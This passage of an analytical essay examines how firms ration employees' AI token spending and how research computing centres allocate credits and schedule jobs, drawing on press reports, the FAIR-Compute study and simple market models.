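The evidence about Meta and AT&T is second-hand. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026), dated 17 June, cites press reports that AT&T had begun to limit some employees' access to the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and that Meta was reining in spending on Anthropic's and other tools. Meta had warned staff that its internal AI use could cost billions of dollars in 2026 and that token budgets were on the way, according to Human Resources Director. 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’* reports that Microsoft later set budget limits for its engineers; "tokenmaxxing" means using as many tokens as possible.

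Leaked memos and statements from spokespeople can show that a usage limit exists, but they give much less evidence of how many people reach it or what work those people give up.

### Why an allowance is usually not a market

Like a user in a Fisher market, an Atlassian engineer has one budget for several products, can't spend it on anything else, and gains nothing from leaving it unspent. But a Fisher market also needs a fixed supply and prices that respond to demand, and a firm that buys tokens from a vendor has neither. In July, OpenAI charged \$5 for a million input tokens on its GPT-5.6 Sol model, however many tokens Atlassian's staff wanted. If one engineer uses less, tokens don't get cheaper for the others, and the firm keeps the money.

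For a single firm, the vendors' supply is also practically unlimited. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Token Economics for LLM Agents* that weekly use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026.

The budgets are also less fixed than they look. A Salesforce employee can go 20 per cent over with a second-line manager's approval, and up to three times over by showing that the spending pays off. Beyond that, the head of the department and the finance team have to agree. Spending is therefore limited partly by the effort of getting approval. In *Our AI agent experience*, an opinion piece written with Joe Mohen, Cohen (2026) reports that hundreds of requests to lift individual limits arrive each day in some environments at Accenture.

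Two of the schemes depart from the model in other ways. Uber's separate limits stop an engineer from moving money to the more useful tool, but an engineer who has spent \$1,500 on Claude Code can still spend another \$1,500 on Cursor. At Accenture, employees can't use the first \$29 for anything else, so a rational employee will spend it on anything even slightly useful. Spending beyond that comes from a project's budget, which could also pay for staff time, so a project leader who watches costs will behave more like a quasi-linear user and buy only the tokens that are worth their price.

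### What staff did with the money

Several firms first encouraged employees to spend on AI. Uber ranked teams on an internal leaderboard by their total use of AI tools, and Fortune (2026) reported in May that the company had used up its AI coding budget for the year in four months. Better tools may also have increased spending, so how much the leaderboard contributed is unknown. Amazon closed a leaderboard that scored staff on their use of its AI platform, after reports that employees were using tokens to raise their scores. Meta has also dropped its leaderboard, according to ITPro.

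These cases resemble the one from 2011 in which users wrote infinite loops to meet a utilisation target. A leaderboard rewards users for spending tokens even when the output is useless, so spending no longer shows which work matters. On a cluster with a fixed supply, this would be worse than a large bill, because the useless requests would raise prices and leave fewer tokens for useful work.

The Salesforce memo describes the opposite behaviour. A team testing the limits was "well under budget by month two with no drop in output". Fisher users leave credits unspent only when they have no more uses for them. The team may have reached that point, since Milano wrote that even heavy users typically spend less than \$100 a month, a tenth of the limit for technical sales staff. Or employees may have held back because managers were watching, as unit leaders manage the budgets like travel expenses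 and staff receive an alert as they approach the limit. Milano was also arguing for the limits, and two months is a short time to notice a drop in output.

A writer for Tom's Hardware, however, knew several developers with token limits whose employers encouraged them to use the whole amount and find new ways to do it. This is only an anecdote, but together with the Salesforce pilot it suggests that what a manager rewards can matter as much as the rule about unused budget.

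Identical allowances also give the same amount to people whose usage differs widely. Cohen estimates that an office worker who asks 30 questions a day uses about 1.3 million tokens a month, which cost roughly \$6, so \$29 would cover almost five times that usage. One Accenture employee who was building a tool for several clients usually spent \$500 to \$1,000. Accenture has found that fewer than 10 per cent of users and workflows account for the vast majority of the bill in nearly every deployment it has examined.

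Heavy users at Accenture tried to get around the change by moving to its Premium plan, which gives employees \$250 of tokens a week, so that their projects wouldn't have to pay. Cox saw messages from these staff, including one asking how to speed up the upgrade. When a firm sets budgets by category, users have a reason to move into a category with a larger budget, much as Ai2's researchers had a reason to label every job HIGH.

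### When a cap becomes a market

The allowance becomes a market budget when employees compete for a supply that the firm can't quickly increase and prices adjust in response. This can happen if the firm runs models on its own cluster, as Google does for training, or if it buys a fixed block of a vendor's capacity in advance.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees and gives each \$29 a month to spend with a vendor. Ninety of them want \$6 worth of tokens and ten want \$750 worth. The ninety spend \$540 in total, the ten spend \$290, and the firm keeps the other \$2,070.

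Now suppose the firm runs the model itself, on a cluster that can produce \$2,900 worth of tokens a month at the vendor's prices, and gives each employee 29 credits. If the light users buy only what they need, the market clears at about 0.12 credits per dollar's worth of tokens. Each light user still gets \$6 worth for less than one credit, and each heavy user gets about \$236 worth, eight times as much as under the cap. If the light users doubled their use, the price would rise by 30 per cent and each heavy user would get about \$182 worth, whereas under the vendor cap the same change would not affect the heavy users.

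Most of the improvement comes from sharing out the unused capacity, which a scheduler could do without prices. Max-min fairness would also give each of the ten heavy users \$236 worth. As in the earlier theory, prices help only when employees can choose between goods, such as a large model and a small one, or daytime and nighttime tokens.

### Arguments over rationing

Firms that ration tokens mainly cite cost. 404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees’ AI Use Because It’s Too Expensive* reports that one company's monthly AI spending tripled to more than \$15 million. Another company, which ITPro does not name, reportedly set no limits and accidentally spent \$500 million on Claude. Uber's chief operating officer said the spending is harder to justify if the company can't link it directly to useful features. Some of the use is also trivial. 404 Media's *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here* draws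 on leaked audio in which Accenture staff identified turning PDFs into presentation slides as a large drain on token budgets.

Forecasts of rising bills are weaker evidence. In July, Accenture (2026) promoted a service for managing token costs by citing a Goldman Sachs projection that token use could grow 24-fold by 2030 while the cost per token falls by 60 to 70 per cent a year. Accenture argued that total spending could still rise. But if prices fell by 60 per cent a year for four years, 24 times as many tokens would cost about 40 per cent less in total than companies spend now. According to Constantin, company spending has tripled even though token prices fell sharply, because agents call models repeatedly.

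Cohen and Mohen argue that firms should ask what a finished piece of work costs, not how many tokens each employee deserves. An agency quoted one of their companies \$60,000 for a website. Three employees who had never built one made it in three days with AI agents, using a few hundred dollars' worth of tokens. A \$29 cap might have stopped them. They think a firm can recover from overspending in the next quarter, but not from falling behind its competitors. However, Cohen and Mohen are investors who favour the technology, and their examples are all successes. They leave out the wages for the three days and any projects that failed.

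The two sides are arguing about different purchases. A cap prevents both the website and the hundredth set of slides, while without a cap an employee pays nothing for either. Charging projects for use, as Accenture does above \$29, gives the choice to someone who pays for the tokens and can judge what they are worth. But it can also penalise a team whose project has a small budget but a good use for AI. Accenture has its own reason to care about token spending, because more than 65 per cent of its bookings are fixed-price contracts, on which extra tokens reduce its profits.

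### Research credits and exchange rates

Unlike company allowances, public research computing has a fixed supply. In the United States, researchers get time on academic supercomputers through the ACCESS programme, which gives projects credits they can use on any of its machines. Projects fall into four tiers, Explore, Discover, Accelerate and Maximize. The FAIR-Compute report on British research computing, by Zachariadis and colleagues, explains that researchers don't have to apply again when they change machines, and recommends a similar arrangement.

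ACCESS bases the exchange rates between machines on benchmarks, which measure how fast each machine runs test programs. Because the rates depend on speed, they don't rise when many users want the same machine.

In the two-team cluster, for example, a new chip is twice as fast as an old one for Team A and four times as fast for Team B. If prices follow a benchmark that puts the speed-up at 3, new hours might cost 1.50 credits and old ones 0.50. Team A then asks for 200 old hours when only 100 exist, and Team B buys 67 new ones. Team A waits for old chips while 33 new hours go unused. If Team A stops waiting and buys those, it does 167 units of work and Team B does 267, the same as when Team A falsely claimed a speed-up of 3. In equilibrium they would do 150 and 300.

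A more careful benchmark would not help, because the right price for a machine depends on who else wants it and what for, as well as on its speed. The computing grid that processes data from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, now uses a benchmark built from real physics programs, with results reproducible to better than 1 per cent. That benchmark measures only how fast a machine is for physics.

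DiRAC, a British computing facility for theoretical physics and astronomy, also awards credits for processor and GPU time after a committee reviews applications. Unused credits expire every quarter, and DiRAC reviews small projects that use less than 50 per cent of their award and large ones that use less than 80 per cent. A group whose code isn't ready therefore has a reason to run something anyway, and DiRAC can't tell from the hours alone whether the run was useful.

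### Interviews and a small survey

For FAIR-Compute, Zachariadis and colleagues interviewed people at seven organisations between February and June 2026. They relied on a claim only if they heard it at organisations with different incentives. People at a university cluster, a national computing service and the government department responsible for public computing independently said that simple scheduling rules work fairly well, but that nobody knows how far they fall short of the best possible schedule.

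Interviewees also described a slow, labor-intensive review process. At some facilities, one round takes 60 to 100 hours of staff time. DiRAC assesses about 67 applications per round, and successful groups learn the result months after the call opens. Google had a similar experience with quarterly quota negotiations. It replaced them with prices, whereas the report recommends a lighter review for small requests.

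The survey had 16 questions and drew ten responses through conference QR codes, LinkedIn and personal contacts. Six came from people who run or support the machines and four from funders and policy staff, so the respondents mostly observe users and aren't typical users themselves. They reported that users systematically pad their time requests. They disagreed about fairness, with some wanting to reward scientific merit and others preferring shares in proportion to funding, equal access, or national priorities.

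Ten responses are too few to show how common any of these views are, but the answers about padding match the interviews and the records from the Theta supercomputer.

Zachariadis and colleagues blame part of the problem on charging for reserved hours rather than useful work. This does make users careless about idle processors within a job, but it encourages them to pad their requests only if the charge stops when the job finishes early. They propose comparing requests with actual use afterwards and adjusting each user's priority, with a grace period for newcomers.

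### How close simple rules came

The simulations in FAIR-Compute used records from Anvil, a cluster at Purdue University, for June 2022 to May 2023. In the real records, Anvil was only about a quarter full, and jobs waited an average of 4.4 minutes when run in order of arrival and 2.3 minutes under the best schedule. The researchers therefore generated busier workloads of similar jobs and relied on those.

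The table gives the results for one of these. Slowdown is the time from a job's submission to its completion, divided by its running time. The benchmark schedule was made with every job known in advance, including its arrival and running times.

| Rule | Average wait (minutes) | Average slowdown | Processor time in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark with full information | 83.5 | 1.76 | 76.6% |
| Order of arrival | 112.7 | 4.11 | 75.5% |
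| Ranking by job size | 81.1 | 1.86 | 73.7% |
| Tuned mix of priorities | 82.8 | 2.05 | 73.7% |

The simple rules could beat the benchmark on waiting time because the benchmark minimised a different, weighted measure of delay and the solver didn't always prove its schedule was the best. Zachariadis and colleagues conclude that operators should tune their schedulers before replacing them. But ranking by size, without any tuning, did slightly better than the tuned mix on both waiting time and slowdown, so the evidence supports simple rules more than it supports tuning.

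A tuning search for the settings with the shortest waits ended with an average wait of 966 minutes, while a search that balanced four goals found settings with a 342-minute wait on a workload with the same description. The first search should have found waits at least as short as the second, so either it tried too few settings or the two workloads differed. Each figure comes from a single run.

Another test gave each of 500 jobs a deadline and a scientific value. The benchmark finished every job on time, while the simple rules finished about 340 and kept only 65 to 68 per cent of the total value. But the simple rules roughly halved the average wait and kept the processors busier, so an operator who looked only at those two measures would have chosen the worse schedule.

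A market might recover some of that lost value, but the test doesn't show how much. One of the simple rules already accounted for each job's value and did no better than the others. Part of the benchmark's advantage came from information about the future, which users in a market wouldn't have either. The report recommends an 18-month pilot of scheduling by value, including tests with users who exaggerate their urgency.

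### Where the British and Google results clash

FAIR-Compute suggests that a shared cluster can keep its scheduler, whereas Google replaced its quotas with a market and reports much higher occupancy. The two studies use different baselines. Sivan and colleagues compared Google's market with fixed pools, in which one unit often could not use another's idle chips. The simple rules in FAIR-Compute already let any waiting job use any free machine, so they start with the sharing that Google had to create.

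Some of Google's gain may therefore come from sharing rather than from prices. Zachariadis and colleagues simulated two clusters without prices, letting each job move to whichever cluster would finish it sooner. When one cluster was busy and the other mostly idle, this cut the average wait from 128 minutes to 4. When both were busy, the wait fell from 134 minutes to 51. Moving jobs this way can crowd out the receiving cluster's own users, though the researchers did not measure that harm.

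The studies also measure success differently. Google reports how many chips are occupied by jobs, but FAIR-Compute's interviewees repeatedly warned that a fully occupied machine can still accomplish little. One director said the amount of science is "poorly correlated" with the hours a project receives. Unlike Google's report, the British report has no evidence on how users respond to prices.

Scarcity probably explains most of the remaining difference. When a cluster is only a quarter full, as Anvil was, the market-clearing price is zero most of the time and a market serves little purpose. Demand for Google's accelerators, by contrast, far exceeds supply. DiRAC already issues budgets, so a market on a crowded British machine would only need to add prices. If groups rush to use credits before they expire, a price that rose in the last weeks of the quarter would give those who can run earlier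 a reason to do so, and they wouldn't have to persuade a committee that their schedule was flexible.
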